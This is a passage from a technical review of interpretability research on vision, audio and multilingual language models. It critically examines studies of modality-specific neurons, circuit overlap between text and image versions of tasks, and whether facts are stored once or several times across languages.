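|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

In both models, more than two-thirds of the neurons have no clear type, so most seem to lie between the categories. Many of the multimodal neurons respond to the same thing in images and in text. For example, one is active on doughnuts in the image and on the word "doughnuts" in the description.

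Xu and colleagues found the clearest visual and text neurons mostly in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal neurons in the upper layers. They suggest that the model processes each modality separately at first and combines them later. But every description in the data came with its image. By the upper layers, attention may have copied visual information about, for example, doughnuts from the image tokens to the word "doughnuts", and a neuron that responds only to visual information could then be active on both. Running the descriptions without their images would distinguish such neurons from those that also respond to text.

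The "unknown" neurons contribute to the model's performance, although the researchers suggest they may be redundant. A neuron that responds very strongly to a single word in each description would count as unknown, because the rule requires at least three text tokens. Removing 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons, all with a high probability of being unknown, lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%.

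They also had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responds to, then used each description to predict that neuron's activations. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.16 for visual neurons and about 0.24 for text and multimodal ones, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A label such as "airplanes and airports" therefore captures only a small part of what a typical neuron does.

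### An early attempt at removal

Xu and colleagues' labels describe what neurons respond to, not what the model needs them for. Huang, Huo and colleagues had already tried to test this in *MINER* (2024) by removing neurons from Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio. They calculated each neuron's importance to each modality from its activations on that modality's tokens, using measures such as the mean and the maximum, and then set the top 2% of neurons to zero. The average score over several tests fell from 0.56 to as low as 0.24 in Qwen2-VL, and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. Removing a random 2% had no effect.

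Huang and colleagues call these neurons modality-specific, but their method doesn't require a neuron to matter more for one modality than for another. A neuron that is important for both text and sound can rank near the top for each. By default they also removed the neurons for all modalities together, so most of their results don't isolate the effect of removing any one modality's neurons.

The table of results for Qwen2-Audio shows the problem. Each row gives the dataset used to select the neurons. MMLU contains only text, LibriSpeech contains recorded speech for the model to transcribe, and VocalSound contains sounds such as coughs.

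| Neurons selected from | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Removing neurons selected from a text-only test harms speech recognition more than removing neurons selected from speech. Removing any of the three sets also reduces the MMLU score to almost zero, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the damaged model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. Only the VocalSound results follow modality, with more damage from removing either of the two audio sets than from removing the text set.

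### The same neurons in two models

Another way to look for shared neurons is to compare a vision-language model with a related text-only model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five such pairs, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the text model written mathematics problems and the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams. Like Zhao and colleagues, they define a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix, and count it as active if zeroing it changes its layer's output by more than a threshold on every problem.

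Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons active in either model, an intersection over union of 0.75. Three other pairs scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Most of the shared units were in the matrices that produce attention keys, so they aren't neurons in the usual sense of feed-forward units.

The models may use similar neurons because they inherited them from the same starting weights, which is a simpler explanation than Cui and colleagues' claim that the models "surprisingly converge on similar internal pathways". A neuron's number within its layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons of a feed-forward layer along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. We should therefore not expect two models trained from independent starting points to use neurons with the same numbers, even if they had learned identical computations. Models that start from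 the same weights will tend to keep the same neurons in the same places.

The fifth pair, LLaVA-Next-8B and a DeepSeek version of LLaMA3, scored 0.48. Cui and colleagues list LLaMA3 as the basis of both models, so nearly all of the overlap could be inherited, although they present the score as evidence that sharing extends across different language models. Running the same test on the common ancestor, before any training on mathematics or images, could show how much was inherited. If the same units are already active there, later training did little to create the overlap.

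The ablation results don't tie the shared units to reasoning either. Zeroing them in three vision-language models reduced every score to zero, including on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. Zeroing the same number of random units from the same layers and matrices lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score from 86.2 to 75.9. The shared units are clearly important, but a model that scores zero on yes-or-no questions has lost the ability to answer at all. Ablating Wang and colleagues' all-shared neurons in BLOOMZ had a similar effect.

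Cui and colleagues also used the shared units to transfer skills. They moved these units' weights in Qwen2.5-VL-7B part of the way towards their values in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised one visual mathematics score from 37.5 to 42.1. The transfer again relies on units matching by position across the two models, which they do because the models share an ancestor.

### Sound and text

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, from October 2026, is the most carefully designed of these studies. It tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: recognising a speaker's emotion, gender or language, or the animal that made a sound. The researchers gave each model audio clips and short written descriptions in separate runs, so that neither could affect the response to the other.

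Each neuron's audio score for the label "angry" was its average activation over the audio tokens of angry clips minus its average for the other emotions. A neuron that averaged 1.5 on angry voices and 0.5 on the rest would score 1.0. Each neuron also had a text score, computed the same way from sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". The cross-modal concept neurons were those that ranked in the top 100 or 200 on both scores.

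For animal sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni, the sound and text lists for the same animal had an average intersection over union of 0.245, which means they shared about 79 of 200 neurons. For different animals, such as the sound of a dog and the text about a cat, the average was 0.093, or about 34 neurons. Chance would give 0.0002. Much of the overlap therefore relates to animals in general or to the task, and a smaller part to the particular animal. Even for the same animal, most neurons in each list are absent from the other.

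The researchers then tested steering and removal separately. To steer a model towards "happy", for example, they played it clips with other labels and shifted the "happy" neurons in the direction that separates text about happiness from text about the clip's real label. This worked significantly better than steering random neurons for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. With strong steering, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% when steering the best random set of neurons.

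Steering can't establish that a model relies on these neurons. The silent clips had no voice to recognise, so the intervention may have supplied the answer. A model could respond to steering even if it normally recognised emotions with other neurons.

To test how much each task relied on its neurons, the researchers zeroed growing numbers of them until accuracy fell by a tenth of its original value. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition reached that point after 1,618 of its neurons were zeroed, or 0.3% of the model's total, while none of the other three tasks did so before 71,812. The task whose neurons were zeroed reached that point first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though one of those ten results is doubtful because it held in only 39% of resamples of the test data. The two exceptions were the animal-sound and spoken-language tasks in DeSTA2.5-Audio, the only one of the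 three models with a frozen language model. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which often reveals the language, but this can't explain the result for animal sounds.

Two controls support the result on Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion task. Replacing "angry" with "furious" and the other labels with synonyms selected many of the same neurons, and removing the neurons selected this way did almost as much damage, so the neurons don't just track one word. Zeroing the neurons only at the audio tokens also harmed emotion recognition before it harmed the other tasks, although this took 12,804 neurons, so the damage can't come only from disrupting how the model processes the question.

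All four tasks use audio, however, so the experiment shows only that neurons which respond to an emotion in both sound and text are needed to recognise it in sound. Showing that both modalities depend on these neurons would also require testing whether the model needs them to recognise emotion in text, such as anger in a letter.

### How image tokens differ from text tokens

A neuron can look visual or textual for reasons that have little to do with modality, such as the number of tokens of each type. Suppose an input has 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and a neuron exceeds the relevant cut-off on 2% of each. It then exceeds the cut-off on 10 image tokens and 2 text tokens, so the example counts as visual under Xu and colleagues' rule, even though the neuron responds to both at the same rate. Huang and colleagues average some of their scores over tokens to avoid this problem, but they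 also use the maximum, which tends to be higher when there are more tokens.

Differences in activation size between images and text can cause a similar error. If a neuron's activation peaks at 10 on images and 2.5 on text, Xu and colleagues' cut-off of 3 removes all of its text responses. Those responses may still distinguish doughnuts from carrots, and later layers may be sensitive to smaller values on text tokens. Shukor and Cord found that image and text vectors occupy different regions of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect a neuron's activations to have the same range on images and text.

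Position can also make a neuron look specific to text or images. One of Xu and colleagues' text neurons is active on the first word of each sentence. It responds to the structure of text, which image patches lack, so a list of its activations can't show whether it would be inactive on images for any other reason. When an image comes before its description, a neuron that is more active at early positions will also look visual.

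The audio study removes much of this by subtracting the average for other labels. Angry and happy clips both arrive as audio tokens, and their descriptions follow almost the same templates, so differences in number, size and position largely cancel out. The subtraction also removes any neuron that responds equally to every sound, so the method can find neurons that sound and text share but would miss a neuron devoted to sound in general.

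## Comparing the circuits for the same task in text and in pictures

A neuron can seem to prefer pictures or words only because the pictures and words are about different things. It is fairer to give a model the same problem as text and as an image, then find the components that each version depends on. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) did this for five tasks. The text and image versions depended on mostly different components, but many of those components could replace each other.

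### Five problems in two forms

In the counting task, the written version lists seven objects, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and asks how many times "tree" appears. The other version shows a picture of the objects and asks the same question. The remaining tasks are:

- working out a sum, either typed or printed on a white image
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row of four
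- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given a name or a photograph
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

Every prompt consists of the data (the list or the image), then the question, then the last token, where the model predicts its answer. The question is worded almost identically in both versions, so any difference between the components the model uses there must come from the data.

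The three models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, all pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Qwen's language model started as a text-only model, while Gemma's learned from images throughout its training. The models were more accurate on text than on pictures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma, for example, counted correctly 89.3% of the time with lists and 73.4% with pictures. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to explain this gap.

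### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. Here a component is one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at one position in the prompt, so a neuron that matters at both the question and the answer counts twice.

Activation patching could measure each component's importance, using activations from another prompt with a different answer, but doing this for every component would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It resembles the gradient score that Schwettmann and colleagues used, except that it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations:

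E = |(a′ − a) × g|

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. The gradient g is the change in the logit difference per unit of activation. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. A gradient from a single input can be misleading if the model responds nonlinearly, so Nikankin and colleagues average it over five inputs on the path from the other prompt's embeddings to the original's. If a is 2.0, a′ is 0.5 and g is 0.4, then E is 0.6, so replacing a with a′ should shift the logit difference by about 0.6.

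Because a′ comes from the same task, E is close to zero for any neuron that has nearly the same value on every prompt, even if the model needs that neuron. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 of them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions left the margin almost unchanged. A circuit found by attribution patching will tend to omit such neurons. If lists and pictures both depend on them, comparing the circuits will understate how much the two tasks share.

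To build a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues ranked components by their average E and kept a percentage from the top. They then gave every component outside the circuit its activation from the other prompt and measured what was left of the logit difference:

faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

LD_full is the logit difference in the intact model, and LD_none is the difference when all the components have the other prompt's activations. If these are 5 and −3, and the circuit alone gives 3.4, its faithfulness is (3.4 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6.4/8, or 80%. For each task, Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness above 80%.

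### Overlap and its ceiling

Because larger circuits overlap more by chance, Nikankin and colleagues rescaled the intersection over union, using random circuits of the same sizes:

normalised overlap = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

A raw overlap of 0.20 becomes 0.16 after correcting for a random level of 0.05. The overall score is the average of the overlap for neurons and the overlap for attention heads, so heads count for half of it even though neurons vastly outnumber them.

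The text and image circuits shared 18% of their components on average, but the overlap varied greatly across the prompt. A word in a list has no single matching patch in a picture, so for the data part of the prompt, Nikankin and colleagues ignored positions and compared only which heads and neurons the circuits contained. The table also gives the results of a test that swapped one part at a time between the two circuits.

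| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Faithfulness after swapping this part |
|---|---|---|
| Data (list or image) | close to 0 | falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | stays high |
| Answer position | 38% | stays high |

A model can be expected to use different components for words and image patches. The 12% is more surprising because the question's tokens are nearly identical in the two versions.

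Circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely, which limits how high these percentages can be. In Qwen's colour task, the text circuit contains 2% of the components and the image circuit 8%. If the question parts of the two circuits had the same size ratio, their intersection over union couldn't exceed 0.25, even if the image circuit contained the whole text circuit. By the same calculation, the maximum averages about 0.40 over all 15 combinations of model and task, which would put the 38% at the answer position close to it. The real maximum could be higher, because the image circuits may be larger mainly at the image, but Nikankin and colleagues don't give the size of each part.

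Some image circuits may also be larger than necessary. Eight of the 30 circuits, seven of them for images, contain 20% of the components. None contains between 10% and 20%, which suggests that the search skipped those sizes.

### Swapping the parts

The swap test measures whether different components can do the same work. Nikankin and colleagues ran the written counting task with the text circuit, but replaced its components at the question with those from the image circuit. They also did the reverse. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the performance with the same number of random components swapped in, and 1 is the performance of the original circuit.

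Swapping the question part or the answer part of the circuits made little difference. The two circuits share few components at the question, but either set works there, so low overlap doesn't show that the model performs different computations.

The swap also bears on whether the two circuits are separate. When the model receives a written list, the image circuit's components are also active at the question and carry enough information to support the right answer, even though attribution patching ranked them lower on written lists. The model evidently doesn't switch from one set of components to the other when a picture replaces a list. To find out whether it needs either set, researchers would have to remove the question part of the text circuit from the intact model and see whether the other components compensate.

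Swapping the data part reduced faithfulness to the random level, and Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this part does something completely different for text and for images. But a failed swap is weaker evidence of different functions than a successful swap is of a shared one. Shukor and Cord found that text and image vectors lie in different regions of the residual stream, so one neuron might detect a tree from the word and another from the image patches. Swapping these neurons would fail even though both detect trees.

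The order of the prompt also matters, because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the picture comes before the question, the model has to process it without any information about whether the question will be about trees or cups. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first instead in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

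When the question came before the image, a simple classifier could tell from an object's image vectors whether the question was about that object. When the preceding text merely described the objects, the classifier did no better than guessing. In Qwen, Song and colleagues added the direction for "relevant" to the vectors of a shape the question wasn't about, or subtracted it from those of a shape the question was about. This changed the model's count as intended about 60% of the time. Putting the question first therefore lets some of the selection happen at the image, whereas in the main experiment it must happen at or after the question. The circuits might divide differently with the question first.

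### Giving early layers a late picture

If the main difference lies in the data, the accuracy gap may arise there too. Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors for each picture with those for the matching text, layer by layer. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any text token, then averaged these values over the image. Similarity rose with depth but peaked only after attention had moved much of the image's information to later positions. The question tokens therefore had to use image vectors that weren't yet very similar to the text vectors.

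Back-patching tests whether this delay matters, and it requires no training. The researchers first run the model on a picture and save the image-token vectors from a later layer. They then run it on the same picture again, inserting the saved vectors at an earlier layer.

Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points, for Qwen recalling facts, to 17.8 points, for Pixtral judging scenes. Without the Pixtral result, the average would be roughly 3.7 points. Back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task.

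Back-patching could also help simply because the image tokens pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the written versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. However, the written versions often had little room to improve. Qwen already got 99.2% of the typed sums right, compared with 67.6% of the pictured ones. Some of the best patches also moved the vectors back only a few layers, such as from layer 11 to layer 7 for Qwen's sums, so the gains may have come from just a few extra layers of processing. But repeating the back-patch lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so more processing isn't always better.

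The experiment supports the idea that image vectors come to resemble text too late for the model to make full use of them, but it leaves about two-thirds of the gap unexplained. The gains were small for facts about people and landmarks, where the model also has to recognise the person or landmark and retrieve stored facts about them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing two circuits is informative only if repeating the search for either one would find much the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many of its subnetworks could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and a single subnetwork often had several valid interpretations. A search that returned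 one of these subnetworks would not show that the others existed.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits found with rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits found by repeating the search with tokens from the same frequency group, so the difference is not in itself evidence of specialisation. The connections found for one group also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

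Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Their method can also detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. They found that the circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure.

They also found that a test can greatly overstate a circuit's accuracy if it keeps every connection leaving a chosen component instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues also kept every outgoing connection, so their circuits may depend on connections that aren't part of the explanation. The problem is probably less severe for them, because most of their components are single neurons, while each feed-forward component in the Pythia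 circuits was a whole block.

Different circuits aren't always interchangeable, however. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind one text task in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published methods. Pairs of circuits shared a median of 4% and a mean of 14% of their connections, compared with about 0.3% for random circuits of typical size. When Mahale tested how the circuits behaved, their agreement was also barely above chance.

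Some of that disagreement comes from size. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, while others had up to 10,000, and circuits of such different sizes can hardly overlap. But the smallest circuits also behaved differently from one another, so size can't be the whole explanation. Two circuits with low overlap may therefore perform the same computation or different ones, and only a test of function, such as the swap, can distinguish these cases.

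Yavuz's experiments with single neurons show that two groups of neurons with no overlap can have the same effect on the same prompt. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one that requires finding Simba before answering "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a prompt that asked only the first step, which usually made the model prefer that step's answer, "Simba" in this example. In many of these cases, two non-overlapping groups from among the 12 could each do this alone (3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B). A ranking method could still return both groups together, as Yavuz's selection did, so circuits found for the same prompt won't necessarily have zero overlap.

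### Would rephrasing the question do the same?

Another experiment suggests that small changes to a task can shift which neurons matter. In *Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Language Models Are Highly Modular*, Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller (2024) trained GIT, a small model, on roughly as much language as a child hears, with images accompanying half of the text. They used attribution patching to find the 100 most important neurons in the text decoder for each subtask of several tests.

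They report separate mechanisms even for slightly different subtasks, but the overlaps varied widely. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, two pairs of subtasks shared about 20% of their top neurons. On VQA, which asks questions about pictures, many pairs shared over 70%. Subtasks from different tests usually had few top neurons in common, though the tests differ in format as well as in the skills they require.

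GIT also used mostly different neurons for the same questions with and without the picture. But on two of the tests, Winoground and MMStar, removing the picture changes the task. In Winoground, the model must choose which of two sentences describes an image, and without the image GIT scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the picture's information into words.

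VQA is more informative, because GIT scored 48.6% without the picture and 52.6% with it, both far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The two circuits still used different neurons. In Flamingo, a second model trained to connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen text decoder, the two circuits shared many neurons, so the separation in GIT isn't a general rule for small models.

When Klerings and colleagues removed GIT's top neurons for VQA and tested it with pictures, performance on some subtasks fell about equally whether the neurons came from the version of the task with pictures or the one without. They suggest that the two sets of neurons may do similar work, or that the versions share more neurons than can be seen in the top 100. The first possibility would match the result of the swap test.

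Klerings and colleagues propose testing whether format explains the separation by paraphrasing every example and checking whether the top neurons change. The same check would help interpret the 12% overlap at the question. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow prompt format, so it is unclear whether a model reuses the same components when the format changes.

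Some evidence suggests that the circuits for two phrasings would overlap more than those for a list and a picture. In Yavuz's experiments, neurons selected with one phrasing of a question had similar effects on other phrasings, but much weaker effects on different questions. In Mahale's experiments, the choice between two prompt variants mattered little. Two analyses of how GPT-2 performed the task disagreed 73.2% of the time, and 72.3% of the time when they used the same variant. Neither result gives an overlap to compare with the 12%, since neurons can work on a new phrasing without being the ones a new search would select.

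A direct test could use the written counting task alone. Researchers would first split the prompts randomly into two halves and find a circuit for each, to measure how much the search results vary when the wording stays the same. They would then compare the circuits for "How many 'tree' are in the sequence?" and "Count the trees in this list". If the circuits overlapped by 90% between the halves and 80% between the phrasings, most of the drop to 12% would be due to the switch to pictures. If the overlap between phrasings was only 20%, rewording the question would change the circuit almost as much as switching from words to pictures.

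## Whether a fact is stored once or several times

Two circuits can share few components and still retrieve the same stored fact, so comparing circuits doesn't show how many times a model stores that fact. Researchers have instead tried editing facts, controlling which language a model learns them in, and making them easier for the model to retrieve.

Suppose a model knows in English that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, but gets the question wrong in Persian. There are at least three possible explanations:

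- Single-route storage: the model learned the fact as a link between English words, and has no such link for Persian.
- Duplicate storage: the model learned the fact separately in each language, and its Persian copy is weak or wrong.
- Blocked access: the model stores the fact in a form that any language could use, but the Persian question fails to reach it, perhaps because the model doesn't recognise Einstein's name in Persian script.

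They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Editing a fact in English | Teaching a new fact in English only | Helping with the Persian question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route storage | Persian doesn't change | Persian doesn't improve | The question has to take the English route |
| Duplicate storage | Persian keeps its own answer | Persian doesn't improve | English helps if its copy is better |
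| Blocked access | Persian changes if it can reach the fact | Persian improves if the model links the two names | Identifying Einstein is enough |

Editing is most informative for facts the model knows in both languages, because if its Persian answer was already wrong, we can't tell from that answer whether the edit carried over to Persian.

Single-route storage and blocked access are hard to tell apart because in both cases the fact is in the weights but the model fails to use it when asked in Persian. If access is blocked, teaching the model that the Persian and English names belong to the same person would fix the failure for everything it knows about Einstein. Under single-route storage, the model would have to learn each fact again in Persian. The same explanations apply if we replace the Persian question with a photograph of Einstein.

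### Knowledge neurons

Early work looked for facts in individual neurons. Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" in 2022 for neurons that hold a particular fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to several languages, using prompts such as "The capital of Tanzania is" with two older models, multilingual BERT and mGPT.

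They scored each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer changes as the neuron moves from a baseline value to its actual one. The baseline comes from the same sentence with a word hidden. For each language, they kept the neurons that scored above a set fraction of the highest score. They called the neurons kept in every language "language-independent knowledge neurons" and reported that editing them changes a fact in all the languages at once.

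The selection doesn't establish that these neurons store the fact. A neuron that promotes the names of African capitals could meet the selection criteria in every language without encoding which capital belongs to Tanzania. Keeping only the neurons common to every language also discards any needed in just one language, so the method can't show that the common neurons are sufficient.

Chen and colleagues also reported that a model can store a fact several times within one language. They looked for pairs of neurons where suppressing either one barely affects the answer but suppressing both ruins it, and called them degenerate knowledge neurons. However, two neurons can pass this test without being copies of each other, because each may be half of a single store. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 higher than that of its only serious rival, and two neurons each contribute 3 to that gap. The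 model gives the right answer a probability of 99.8%. Without one neuron the probability is still 95.3%, and without both it is 50%.

### Editing in one language and asking in another

*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tests for duplicate storage by editing a fact to a wrong answer in one language and checking whether the wrong answer appears in the others. Its dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and 7 scripts. The models tested, which include BLOOM, Llama 2 and Mistral, have 7 billion parameters and date from 2022 and 2023.

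Before any editing, the models answered correctly for 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in the average language. Perfect sharing across languages could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about 54%, not the 150% stated in the abstract. Even 54% is probably too high, because a model got credit for a fact if it answered one of three wordings correctly in any of 13 languages, so some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses.

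For each language, Ifergan and colleagues then edited 500 facts that the model had recalled correctly. BLOOM had the most sharing between languages with different scripts. When it recalled a fact correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with another script 36% of the time, but edits carried over only 8.4% of the time. Edits carried over more often among Cyrillic-script languages than between Cyrillic and Latin ones, although the models' answers agreed more often between Cyrillic and Latin. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers don't imply shared storage. Three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87.

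This is good evidence that the edits are often specific to a script, but weaker evidence about how the original facts are stored. The researchers counted an edit as shared only if the new answer appeared in the other language. If an English edit erased the old answer in Hindi without installing the new one, it would count as not shared, even though it would suggest that the original fact was stored once for both languages.

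*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) identifies where edits made in one language fail in others. The team edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

Their editing methods treat the output weights W of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the name "Albert Einstein" form a key k, and the product Wk is a value that carries information about him. An edit changes W so that the English key k₁ returns a value leading to the new answer. If r₁ is the required change in the value, a method called ROME adds to W the matrix

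ΔW = r₁ k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Here C describes the keys that the block normally receives. If the Hindi version of the question produces the key k₂, the same edit changes its value by αr₁, where

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

When the two keys are the same, α is 1 and the edit arrives at full strength. An edit made directly in Hindi would have changed the value by r₂ instead. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into γr₁, which points along r₁, and a remainder r⊥ at right angles to it. The relative squared error is then

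‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The table gives their results for ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The remainder is the length of r⊥ divided by the length of r₁.

| Language | α | γ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 |

In Hindi, the English edit has only 2.5% of its full strength. Even at full strength, it would make only part of the change that a Hindi edit makes. The part it would miss accounts for about 95% of the squared error, and choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced that part only to between 0.77 and 0.80.

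Verma and colleagues then trained the model to produce similar vectors for the same fact in different languages. This raised α from 0.025 to 0.618 for Hindi and from 0.015 to 0.517 for Urdu, but hardly changed the remainder. Although the edits became easier to reach, they did not consistently succeed more often. The share of successful edits rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu, stayed near 50% in Hindi and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German.

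The difference between r₁ and r₂ is weaker evidence against a common store than it first appears. By the table's figures, their cosine similarity is roughly 0.25 for Hindi and 0.46 for German, while random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.01. The English and Hindi edits are therefore much more similar than chance would predict, although some of this similarity may come from a direction that all edits share. The model also has to produce different words in the two languages, which could by itself make r₁ and r₂ differ.

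ROME is also a poor editor at this layer. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. By this measure, ROME's English edits succeeded only 50.8% of the time when tested in English, less often than in German. AlphaEdit, a newer method, gives a clearer result, succeeding 97.0% of the time in English, 89.6% in German and between 54% and 59% in the other three languages. Those lower rates may still overstate how well the edits transfer, because a model that didn't know a fact in Hindi could prefer the new answer about half the time without any edit.

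Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer an editing method changes need not be where the model stores the fact. These methods attach a new response to the English key instead of finding and replacing the old record. The new response can therefore be limited to English even if the model used the old record for every language.

### Teaching a fact in one language

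Training experiments avoid this problem because the model learns the fact in the ordinary way. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts to the training data, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in different wordings. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about the facts.

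To measure how much exposure in one language helps in another, the researchers fitted the equation

acc_A = c + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, acc_A is the accuracy in language A, and c is a constant. The ratio β_B / β_A compares the effect on acc_A of one exposure in language B with that of one in language A. If an Arabic text raises Arabic accuracy by 0.05 points and an English text raises it by 0.005, the English text has 10% of the effect of the Arabic one. The reported score averages this percentage over both directions. Accuracy levels off as exposures accumulate, so the score is an average, and the relative effect of an exposure can vary.

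The table shows the scores for models with 360 million parameters.

| Training languages | Value of an exposure in the other language |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7% |
| Two copies, identical embeddings at the start | 78.6% |

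The most revealing test uses the two copies of English. Their words, grammar and subject matter are the same, but the model receives every word of the second copy as a different token. Learning a fact in one copy didn't help the model in the other, since small negative scores like this one are consistent with zero. With 7 billion parameters, the score was still −1.5% for the two copies, though it rose to 5.9% for English and Arabic. The two copies don't differ in grammar or culture, so separate tokens are enough to cause the failure.

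Sharing tokens also helped with real languages, but only when the tokens had the same meaning. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent, keeping Arabic word order and grammar, the score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. It was 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary so that the English words no longer matched the Arabic ones in meaning, and −0.3% when they instead spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters.

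These results may exaggerate the separation in ordinary models. The two copies of English don't share even digits or punctuation. The training text in the English–Arabic experiment never included the same document in both languages, while large web collections contain many pages that connect one language to another. The models were also small by current standards. A model can process familiar words such as "book" in a common middle stage and still fail to share facts about an obscure company across languages.

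Gaber and colleagues describe the outcome as learning the same fact separately in each language, with the drawback of storing it twice. Their score alone can't distinguish this from blocked access, because an Arabic question about Cultramive might fail if the model never learned that the Arabic and English spellings name the same company. That missing link could also explain why replacing words recovered only 12.6%. Dictionaries don't contain invented names, so the method must convert the Arabic spelling letter by letter, and the result may not match the English spelling.

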